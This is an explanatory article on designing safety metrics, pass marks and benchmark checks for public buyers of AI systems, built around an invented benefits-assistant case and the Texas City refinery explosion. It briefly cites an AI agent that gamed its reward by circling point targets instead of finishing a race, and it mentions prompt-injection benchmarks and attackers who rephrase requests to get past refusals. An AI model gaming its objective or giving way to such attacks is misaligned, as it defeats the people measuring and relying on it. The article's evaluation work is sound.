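# Specifying and monitoring safety metrics for AI developers and their contractors

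## The parties, the measures and what a contract leaves out

A safety metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a defined quantity, with a stated way of measuring it, used to judge whether an AI system or the company behind it is safe. Examples include the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses and the number of harmful incidents that users report in a year. Some authors call these metrics "indicators". Many come from a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and others come from audits, company records or complaints. Government buyers use safety metrics to choose suppliers and set payments, regulators use them to decide what a company may release, and outside groups use them to compare companies in public.

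Intended performance here means everything the buyer or regulator wants from a system, including what nobody has written down or can measure. No metric captures all of it, and a company judged by a metric has reason to improve its score whether or not the rest improves.

### Who measures whom

Several organisations are usually involved in one AI product. The developer trains the model. An integrator may build a product on that model and sell it. An evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer, tests the model or its safeguards. A contractor is any firm that owes work under a contract. A developer can be a contractor to a government and also have contractors of its own, so the word means little unless one specifies whom the contractor works for.

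A government department that buys an AI system has to judge the developer or integrator that sells it. Economists call the department the principal and the seller its agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the standard problem, in which the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does and the agent may serve itself at the principal's expense. The department sees a demonstration, some test scores and, later, complaints, but not any shortcuts the seller took.

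Developers are also buyers, hiring evaluators and other contractors, for instance to prepare training data. An evaluator's work is hard for a developer to judge, because a report of no problems can mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator did not search carefully. Departments and regulators may then rely on a report that they neither commissioned nor paid for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the broader complaint that the tests are developed in the same commercial environment as the products, under the same competitive pressure.

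Regulators and the public judge developers without buying anything from them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a public scorecard that grades AI companies from A+ to F. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, no company did better than D+ on "existential safety", the category for threats to humanity as a whole, and six of the nine got an F. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, working largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

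Reviewers in that position depend on what companies choose to show. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and that Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing models. Unlike several of its competitors, Mistral lets users download and modify its models. A low grade may therefore partly reflect an unanswered survey or an unsuitable framework, as well as weak safety. Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, the mean fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the same edition added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and included companies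 it had not scored before.

The same government can both buy from a developer and regulate it. NDTV reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic, a US developer, in 2026 over disagreements on AI safety. It also reports that the US government, on national security grounds, stopped the company from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners for part of June that year.

### Four kinds of measure

Auditors of public programmes have long sorted measures by their place in the sequence from funding to results. GAO's *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011), a glossary from the audit office of the US Congress, defines process measures as the type or level of activity, output measures as the direct products and services, and outcome measures as the results of those products and services. Inputs, the resources a programme uses, come before all of these.

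Input measures track resources such as staff and computing power. One example for AI is the share of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes counting researchers and measuring how companies divide their computing power, to track how far AI systems have taken over AI research. It rates both measures as relatively straightforward for companies to collect and feasible for outsiders to estimate from public sources. Restricted to safety work, the same measures would show how much effort a developer puts into safety, but not whether that effort produces any findings.

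A process measure records whether a company did something, such as run a stated set of tests before release. Outsiders can also check whether a company has promised to do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks for such promises item by item in the documents where developers describe how they manage severe risks. xAI's document scored 0% for an executive risk officer and 0% for a committee advising management on risk, because it mentions neither. It scored 25% for a system to track and monitor risks. The assessment praised it for naming the exact benchmarks the company uses, but found little detail on how the company manages risk overall. The scores rate only what a document says, so a company that had an excellent risk officer but never mentioned one would also get 0% on that item.

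Outputs are what the system itself delivers, which for a chatbot means its answers. Refusal rates, error rates and most safety benchmarks measure outputs. These tests are easy to repeat, and two people who run the same test in the same way should get similar results. But consistent results don't establish construct validity, which is whether the test measures the property in its title.

Outcomes are what happens to people, such as lost money, a worsened illness or a successful cyberattack. The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems, and a count of those reports would be an outcome measure. Such a count comes only after the harm and depends on who reports it. It also does not show how much of the harm the system caused. GAO's glossary lists a separate tool for that, the impact evaluation, which compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened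 without the programme.

Measures closer to harm are harder to collect, so people who must produce a number every year tend to go back to measures further from it. In *'Improving ratings'* (2009), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described this in British universities, where audits dealt less with the education of students than with the institution's provision for it. AI scorecards show some of the same tendency. For example, ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern information sharing.

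### An invented example: the benefits assistant

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A public agency pays out housing and disability benefits. It wants an online assistant that tells people what they can claim and how, and it expects about 20,000 conversations a month. It buys the assistant from an integrator, which builds it on a developer's model and pays the developer under a separate contract. The agency therefore has no contract with the developer. An outside evaluator tests the assistant before launch. The case does not yet specify who pays the evaluator.

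The agency's staff write down what they want, and mark what a test could score.

| What the agency wants | Could a test score it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on who qualifies and for how much | Yes | For a made-up claimant, the rules give a right answer |
| Handing difficult cases to a human adviser | Yes | The evaluator can write easy and difficult cases and count the hand-overs |
| Refusing to help forge evidence for a claim | Yes | The evaluator can make such requests and count the refusals |
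| Keeping one claimant's details from another | Partly | A test can try the known tricks; it cannot rule out an unknown one |
| Equally good help for people who write badly or in a second language | Partly | The result holds for the languages and mistakes in the test |
| Clear and considerate explanations | Partly | People can grade them, but the graders will disagree |
| Right answers after the benefit rules or the model change | Not in advance | Somebody has to test again after each change |
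| Nobody goes without money they were entitled to because of the advice | No | It means following claimants for months and estimating what they would have done without the assistant |
| Sensible behaviour in situations nobody has thought of | No | Nobody can write the test question |
| Early warning from the integrator and developer when they find a fault | No | This is the conduct of firms, which no test of the software reaches |

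### Why the contract has gaps

The agency might hope to write the lower rows of that table into its contract. In theory it could sign what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. In practice, even simple contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what each side owes in every situation that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise does not state these exceptions.

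Contracts leave out some situations because nobody foresees them. The benefits agency cannot write a clause about a trick for extracting personal data that nobody has invented yet. Developers have the same problem when they specify what a model should aim for in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. They argue that such misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. If they are right, the model covered by the agency's incomplete contract also has gaps in its training objective.

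Other qualities are obvious to both sides but impossible to prove to a judge. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) bases its analysis of public contracting on this case. In its example, a government hires a contractor to run a prison. Both can see how good the service is, but outsiders cannot verify it, so no enforceable contract can depend on it. The contractor may then hire cheaper or fewer guards without breaking any term. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the quality of welfare services is similarly hard to specify. In the invented case, the agency and the integrator might read the same fifty conversations and agree that the assistant is curt with distressed people, but a court would still need to know which term of the contract that breaches.

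Drafting also takes time, as does gathering evidence that would stand up in a dispute. If a benefits lawyer needed ten minutes to check each of the assistant's 20,000 monthly conversations, checking them all would take more than 3,300 hours a month. So the agency will check a sample or rely on the evaluator's test.

Parties also leave some gaps deliberately. A party that knows the contract omits a situation may keep quiet because raising it would reveal valuable information, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list among the strategic reasons for incompleteness. For example, a developer that knows its model gets worse in long conversations has little reason to propose a clause about them. Both sides may also leave a matter open and expect to renegotiate when they know more, which seems reasonable for a product whose underlying model may change during the contract.

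Economists disagree about how serious this problem is. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties able to foresee their possible payoffs do not need to describe every situation in advance. They could agree on a "message game", a procedure in which each side reports what it has seen and the payments make honesty worthwhile. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied that this fails in a sufficiently complex setting if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged the debate unsettled in 2016 and added that nobody observes such elaborate mechanisms in practice. Their absence in practice probably matters more to an agency with a contract to sign than the theoretical dispute does.

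Hart and colleagues call the power to decide what a contract leaves unspecified the residual rights of control. In their model, whoever owns the facility holds this power, so a private contractor, unlike a public employee, can make a cost-saving change without the government's approval. The contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically too strong because it ignores the damage to quality that the contract doesn't cover. The model is theoretical and was developed with prisons in mind, but AI contracts can leave similar gaps. If the agency's contract does not mention which model the assistant runs on, the integrator can move to a cheaper one. Hart and colleagues do not analyse regulation, but their argument extends to it because, as they note, any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract.

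### Goodhart's law

Gaps in a contract do more harm because a good score on the measured part may not mean good performance on the rest. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, people who gain or lose by a measure find ways to improve it without improving what it stood for. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

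Goodhart's law has a weaker and a stronger version. Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In Strathern's popular version, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". A newsletter post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that the popular version cannot be right, because Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, and so was hardly against targets, even ones based on a disputed and inaccurate price index. Issues in Science and Technology takes the opposite view, that every metric decays under enough pressure, but the cases it gives show only that decay happens, not how fast. Goodhart's "tend to" is the safer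 reading, and it leaves a buyer to work out how much pressure a given score can withstand.

Suppose the benefits agency pays the integrator by the share of eligibility questions the assistant answers correctly. The integrator will put its best people on those questions and put off work for claimants who write in a second language. The effort is lopsided, but claimants still gain from better eligibility answers. If the integrator instead tunes the assistant to the evaluator's made-up claimants, the score rises but real claimants get the same answers as before. This is gaming, which means raising a measured score without a matching gain in intended performance.

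## Turning intended safety into indicators and pass marks

A safety score can mislead a buyer even when nobody games it, because it may measure the wrong danger. The 2005 explosion at a Texas oil refinery is one of the best-documented examples.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without draining any. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack and its vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people, all contractors working in and around temporary trailers, and injured another 180.

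Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, includes that claim but also shows that "loss of containment" incidents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In these incidents, material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. BP tracked them but did not use them to manage the refinery.

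The two figures could move in opposite directions because they have different causes. A company cuts routine injuries such as slips and falls with rules and protective equipment. It prevents explosions by keeping pipes, valves and alarms in working order, and explosions are so rare that in most years they add nothing to the injury rate. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling its major hazards.

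That mistake affected decisions. CSB found that BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved, and BP raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004. The federal workplace regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to plants that might explode. The Baker panel noted that other refiners also relied on injury rates, so the practice cannot by itself explain the explosion, but it does help explain why managers did so little about the many warnings they had.

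### Early-warning and after-the-fact indicators

Injury counts and leak counts are lagging indicators, which record things that have already gone wrong. Leading indicators track whether the precautions are in working order. Texas City had some of these too, including the share of process-safety action items that staff closed, which fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. According to the CSB, the manager in charge said the rate had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003.

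HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for every important precaution. The leading indicator comes from a routine check that people are doing what the precaution requires. The lagging indicator counts how often the precaution failed, including near misses. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance". The two indicators are most informative when their results conflict. For example, if every inspection is on time but leaks still increase, the inspections are probably superficial or aimed at the wrong equipment.

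Early-warning indicators are often easy to satisfy on paper. At Texas City, staff ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without completing them. These indicators also do not predict accidents. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, warns that leading indicators are no more predictive than lagging ones, and the Baker panel pointed out that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

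The panel called it ill-advised to rely mainly on lagging indicators. But the count of leaks at Texas City was a lagging indicator, and it had been rising for two years, so monitoring the right hazard would have helped at least as much as looking for earlier signs of it.

A pre-launch test of an AI system gives earlier warning than complaints or confirmed incidents, because it can find a fault before anyone relies on the system's answers.

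### From hazards to indicators

HSE has companies begin with what could go wrong, then identify the precautions against it, and only then choose what to measure. The following procedure adapts that order to a buyer of an AI system:

1. List the hazards.
2. For each hazard, state a claim that evidence could show to be false.
3. Choose indicators for the claim, including at least one early-warning and one after-the-fact indicator.
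4. Fix the unit and the denominator.
5. Weight failures by severity.
6. Set the pass mark before anyone has seen a score.
7. Record what no indicator covers.

The list of hazards can easily be incomplete, because people leave out what they think could never happen. At Texas City, staff had recorded overfilling the tower as not a credible scenario. Yet in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the instrument that measured its level. HSE suggests involving employees who know first-hand how systems deteriorate. For the benefits agency in the invented example, these would be the advisers who already handle claimants' mistakes.

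A claim needs a population, an event and a rate so that an evaluator can try to disprove it. "The assistant is accurate" lacks all three. A testable version would be "Where the written rules settle the matter, fewer than 1 in 100 of the assistant's answers on entitlement are wrong." Test items may come from an existing benchmark if it measures the property in question.

Indicators are hard to compare when sites count in different units. BP decided in 2003 to track overdue inspections across its refineries, but the refineries counted different things. Toledo counted each point at which staff measured the thickness of a pipe wall, and reported 1,803 overdue points at the end of 2005. Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many such points, and reported 362. Whiting counted both ways, and BP's corrected figures for the same date were 250 overdue systems and 51,870 overdue points. The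 Baker panel said the mixture made the indicator less useful, but did not say which unit was better. It also doubted the Cherry Point refinery's almost perfect record, because the panel's consultants found overdue inspections there. A buyer who receives a run of zeros should check how the supplier counts.

AI tests have the same problem. Suppose the assistant gives 500 answers in 100 conversations, and five answers are wrong, each in a different conversation. The failure rate is 1% by answer or 5% by conversation, and a supplier will naturally quote the lower figure. The denominator should also leave out cases where the failure could not have happened. If the agency divided successful forgery requests by all conversations, the rate would fall whenever more people asked about opening hours.

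The next table applies the first four steps to the agency's assistant, using invented rates. For each hazard, the last column lists a second indicator that should get worse if the integrator improves the first in the easiest way.

| Hazard | Claim | Early warning | After the fact | Paired indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on entitlement | Fewer than 1 in 100 answers are wrong | Wrong answers per 100 test questions | Wrong advice confirmed on appeal, per 10,000 conversations | Answerable questions that it declines |
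| One claimant's details reach another | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | Leaks per 10,000 test conversations | Confirmed leaks per 10,000 conversations | Claimants refused their own details |
| Help with forging evidence | It helps with fewer than 1 in 100 such requests | Requests helped, per 100 forgery requests in the test | Forgeries traced to the assistant, per 10,000 conversations | Honest requests about evidence that it refuses |
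| A difficult case never reaches an adviser | It misses fewer than 1 in 20 such cases | Missed hand-overs per 100 difficult test cases | Missed hand-overs that advisers find, per 100 cases reviewed | Easy cases handed over needlessly |

### Pairing indicators

The agency should measure harmful answers and needless refusals together, and require the integrator to pass on both. Otherwise, the integrator could get a perfect score on forgery simply by making the assistant refuse every question about evidence, and a claimant who asked how to get a doctor's letter would get no help.

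A single accuracy figure is not enough. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for public buyers from the nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, advises looking beyond accuracy to precision and recall, which can trade off against each other. For refusals, recall is the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, and precision is the share of refused requests that were harmful.

Suppose a test has 100 forgery requests and 900 honest ones. One version of the assistant refuses 90 of the forgery requests and 45 of the honest ones, which gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 67%. A stricter version refuses 99 forgery requests and 297 honest ones, so its recall rises to 99% and its precision falls to 25%. A third version refuses nothing, so it helps with all 100 forgery requests, but its accuracy is still 90% because 90% of the requests are honest.

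Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 20 of the agency's 20,000 monthly conversations involved forgery, the first version would refuse about 18 of those and about 1,000 honest ones. Its precision would fall below 2%, although its behaviour had not changed. It is better for a contract to state two rates, harmful answers per harmful request and refusals per honest request, since a change in the mix of requests does not by itself change either one.

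Pairing two rates guards only against shortcuts that someone has anticipated. For example, tuning the assistant to the test's wording could improve both rates at once.

### Weighting by severity

A plain count treats all failures alike, and the refining industry has moved away from such counts since the 2005 Texas City explosion. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard for process-safety indicators in 2010, and its 2021 edition made severity weighting mandatory, as CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* records. The standard also sorts indicators into four tiers. The first two suit national public reporting, and the other two are for use inside a single plant. This split is sensible because a measure that helps one site find its faults may be useless for comparing companies.

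For the benefits assistant, the agency might give 1 point to an error that wastes a claimant's afternoon, 10 to one that costs a claimant a month's benefit and 100 to a leak of someone's address. A version with 30 one-point errors then scores 30, while a version with five one-point errors and one leak scores 105. A plain count of failures would have ranked the second version much better, with six against 30.

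Weights are value judgements, so the agency should set them itself, and early. *Best practices in AI procurement*, also from the Open Contracting Partnership, tells buyers to build their criteria before reading any proposals and to give each criterion an explicit weight. Otherwise a buyer who already likes one supplier can choose weights that favour it.

Adding up the points with the weights above, however, would let an integrator make up for a leaked address by avoiding 100 trivial errors. The agency may decide that no number of avoided trivial errors makes up for such a leak, and a woman hiding from a violent former husband would certainly think so. The worst hazards therefore need separate pass marks, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure. A weighted total is more useful for comparing the ordinary failures that remain.

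### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose the evaluator asks the assistant 300 independent questions about entitlement, and the assistant passes if it gets no more than three wrong. Three in 300 is 1%, the same figure as in the agency's claim, but the result also depends on which 300 questions the evaluator happened to draw. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in 300 is C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k), where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. The chance of passing is the sum of this expression for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

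| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 3% | 2% |

An assistant with a 2% failure rate, twice what the agency wants, still passes the test about 15% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 1% fails it about 35% of the time. If the integrator may try again with fresh questions, the 2% assistant has a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The contract therefore has to set the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

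A stricter pass mark lets fewer unsafe assistants through but fails more safe ones. If the agency allowed no failures, the 2% assistant would almost never pass, but an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the rate the agency accepts, would fail 78% of the time. A longer test reduces both errors. With 3,000 questions and a limit of 30 failures, the 2% assistant would almost never pass and the 0.5% assistant almost always would. An assistant at exactly 1% would still pass only slightly more than half the time, and no realistic test length would change that much, so a sensible integrator will aim for a rate well below 1%.

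The agency also has to decide what a pass should mean. Three failures in 300 questions are compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, but they are poor evidence that the rate is below 1%, because the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. That bound is the highest true rate at which an assistant would still fail three or fewer of the 300 questions at least 5% of the time. If the agency wants good evidence that the rate is below 1%, it should require no failures in 300 questions or at most three in about 775, because an assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass either test only about 5% of the time.

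The looser reading may be enough for ordinary errors, but when a failure does serious harm, the integrator should have to show that its rate is low.

### When the test finds no failures

A test with no failures is still consistent with a range of failure rates. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication.

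A run of 300 clean conversations shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. For an assistant with 20,000 conversations a month, that still allows up to 200 failures a month. To support the agency's claim of fewer than one leak in 10,000 conversations, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean ones, or six weeks of the assistant's expected traffic. If one conversation leaked, the evaluator would need about 47,000 in total, with no further leaks. An assistant that only just met the claim would almost certainly leak at least once in 30,000 conversations. To have an even chance of completing them without a leak, it would need a true leak rate of about 1 in 43,000.

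Software can run 30,000 test conversations far faster than surgeons can perform operations, but somebody still has to write varied cases and detect the leaks. For rare and serious failures, the agency will usually do better to check a precaution directly. If the database releases only the logged-in person's record, the evaluator can examine that restriction and try to break it. This gives the agency evidence about the leak that it could not get from any practical number of ordinary conversations.

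Some statisticians think the 3/n rule should not be used for decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the clean trials with what they already know and report the full range of uncertainty, since bounds meant to be conservative can have the opposite effect in later calculations. It concludes, "It is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose one supplier has 3,000 clean trials and another has 300. Their upper bounds are 0.1% and 1%, but the second supplier's product may be just as safe. An agency that compared only the bounds would choose the first supplier because it had run more trials.

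Another problem, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues, is that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose the assistant passes separate tests for six hazards, each with 300 independent trials and no failures. Each hazard's upper bound is about 1%, so the six bounds add up to about 6%. But all six rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. The chance of seeing no failures in any of the six tests depends on the sum of the six rates, and the 95% upper bound on that sum is still about 1%.

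These criticisms are sound for a buyer's private judgement. In a contract, though, the two sides would have to agree on what prior knowledge to assume, and the integrator has an incentive to present its past record favourably. The 3/n rule does not require this agreement, so the agency could use it to set the pass mark and use everything it knows to decide whether to buy.

### Related questions and hostile users

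These figures all assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the assistant will handle. But test questions are often related. An evaluator might write 30 stories about claimants and make ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the assistant misunderstands one story, it may get all ten versions wrong.

In the extreme case, where an assistant fails either every version of a story or none, the 300 questions amount to 30 independent trials. A test with no failures then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent questions. If the test allows at most three failures, a single misunderstood story is enough to fail it, so an assistant must handle all 30 stories to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 55% of the time, compared with 15% if the questions were independent.

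Real tests usually fall in between. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each story and r measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and r at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 questions carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. This is only an approximation, especially when failures are rare, but it is much safer than treating all 300 as independent. The evaluator should say before the test how it produced the questions, and report afterwards how many different stories failed as well as how many questions.

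Hostile users cause a different problem because they do not pick their requests at random. Suppose the assistant refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 ways of asking for a forged tenancy agreement. Someone who keeps rephrasing the request may find the wording that works, and can then post it online for others to copy. The failure rate among actual forgery requests could then approach 100%, even though the assistant has not changed since the test. The 3/n rule does not limit this rate, because it covers only requests drawn the same way as those in the test.

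For hazards with an adversary, the safety claim should state how much effort the attacker is assumed to make. The agency could require that two skilled testers, with a week each and access to the assistant's instructions, find no request that reliably produces a forged document. If they find none, the evaluator can report that these testers did not succeed in that time, without turning the result into a percentage. This is weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do in a month. If the testers do find a way in, the time they took indicates how hard it was, and a second attempt after the repair can show whether it has become harder.

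### Recording what no indicator covers

Some of what the agency wants, such as sensible behaviour in unforeseen situations and early warning of faults, will not fit into its table of indicators. If the paperwork leaves these out, a reader may assume that a product that passes on every indicator is safe.

The agency should therefore keep a short list of the gaps beside the results. Each entry needs a reason, a named person who monitors the matter by other means, and a review date. For unforeseen situations, that person might be an adviser who reads conversations sampled from live use. For late warnings about faults, it might be the contract manager, who can compare the date the integrator learned of a problem with the date it told the agency. HSE's procedure ends with a review of the indicators and their tolerances, and the agency should check then whether anything on the list has become measurable.

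Reporting results upwards also creates gaps. BP's refineries reported their figures separately, but managers combined them before they reached executives, and the Baker panel thought this may have made it harder for executives to see trends at individual sites. Similarly, averaging the assistant's results across all claimants could hide poor results for people writing in a second language, so the agency's directors should see the separate figures and the list of gaps along with the overall figure.

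## Checking what an existing safety benchmark covers

The benefits agency does not have to write every test question itself, because researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks. An integrator may well include scores from some of them in its bid. Before writing such a score into a contract, the agency should find out what the benchmark claims to measure, how its makers chose the items, whether the scoring is correct, whether scores still distinguish between products, and whether anyone tested the product in the form claimants will use.

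### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Safety cannot be observed directly either, so a benchmark's score is informative only to the extent that its tasks and scoring rule are a good proxy for safety.

Suppose someone offers the agency a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions on welfare law. It has content validity if the questions cover every important part of the subject, including appeals and backdated claims. Ecological validity depends on how closely the task resembles real use, and choosing one of four answers is not much like advising a worried claimant. The benchmark has predictive validity if products with higher scores later give fewer wrong answers. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from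 other tests of welfare advice, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of something else, such as general reading ability.

Few benchmarks come with all this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

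The review describes benchmarks in general better than safety benchmarks, because only 8% of the 445 benchmarks it covers dealt with alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people want. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When pairs of the experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are rough. A buyer should still expect to do some of the checking that the benchmark's makers left undone.

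### What the score tracks

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score for each of 26 chat models. They compared how the models ranked on that score and on various safety benchmarks, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers by how well they suit human preferences, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher MT-Bench score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

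A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. If more capable models do give less dangerous advice, the agency benefits from choosing one. The correlation becomes a problem when the agency wants to know what a developer has done about safety in particular. MT-Bench is also easy to criticize as a safety benchmark, since it mainly measures how much people like the answers.

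Later work has also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and grouped the benchmarks described as measuring similar things. Within the safety groups, the rankings of models often agreed only weakly. Sometimes two benchmarks with the same answer format agreed better than two on the same subject. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. According to the paper, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

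A buyer cannot swap one bias benchmark for another if their results agree only weakly. Weak agreement does not prove that either benchmark is bad, because two sound tests may define bias differently.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reached a similar result for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models from 2024 and 2025 completed all three benchmarks, and a different model ranks first in each column below.

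| Model | R-Judge: safe records judged safe | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st of 18) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |

Llama-3.1-8B's first place may partly reflect incompetence. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries a task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest score of the 18 models on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. An agency that relied on such a score could find that the next, more capable version of the model was more dangerous.

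The correlation between safety and capability also depends on the formula for the safety score. On R-Judge, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records), but only 0.16 with the success rate on safe records alone. So a supplier's claim that a safety score "is independent of capability" means little without the formula.

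Wang and colleagues found one case of fairly strong agreement. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful requests worded to get around a model's restrictions, even after they adjusted for general knowledge. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests rather than safety as a whole. A contract that uses either test should name that behaviour and avoid the word "safety".

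### How the items were chosen

Any set of test questions is a sample of all the questions that could be asked, and benchmark makers often use whatever material is easily available. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on such material and a further 27% relied on it in part. One example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how it performs with larger numbers.

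A benefits benchmark built from the agency's own published questions and answers would have the same weakness. Those pages cover common situations and probably leave out people like a claimant with two part-time jobs who moved house mid-month. Such people are the most likely to need advice.

Another drawback of published items is that the public text used to train models may include the questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. Models tested on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, did markedly worse when researchers gave them new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. The agency's evaluator can make the same check by writing new items to the benchmark's specification and comparing the two scores. A held-out test, whose items the tested party has not seen, is better still.

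### Whether the scoring is right

One quick check on a scoring rule is to work out what a useless product would get. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, and its F1 would be

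2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

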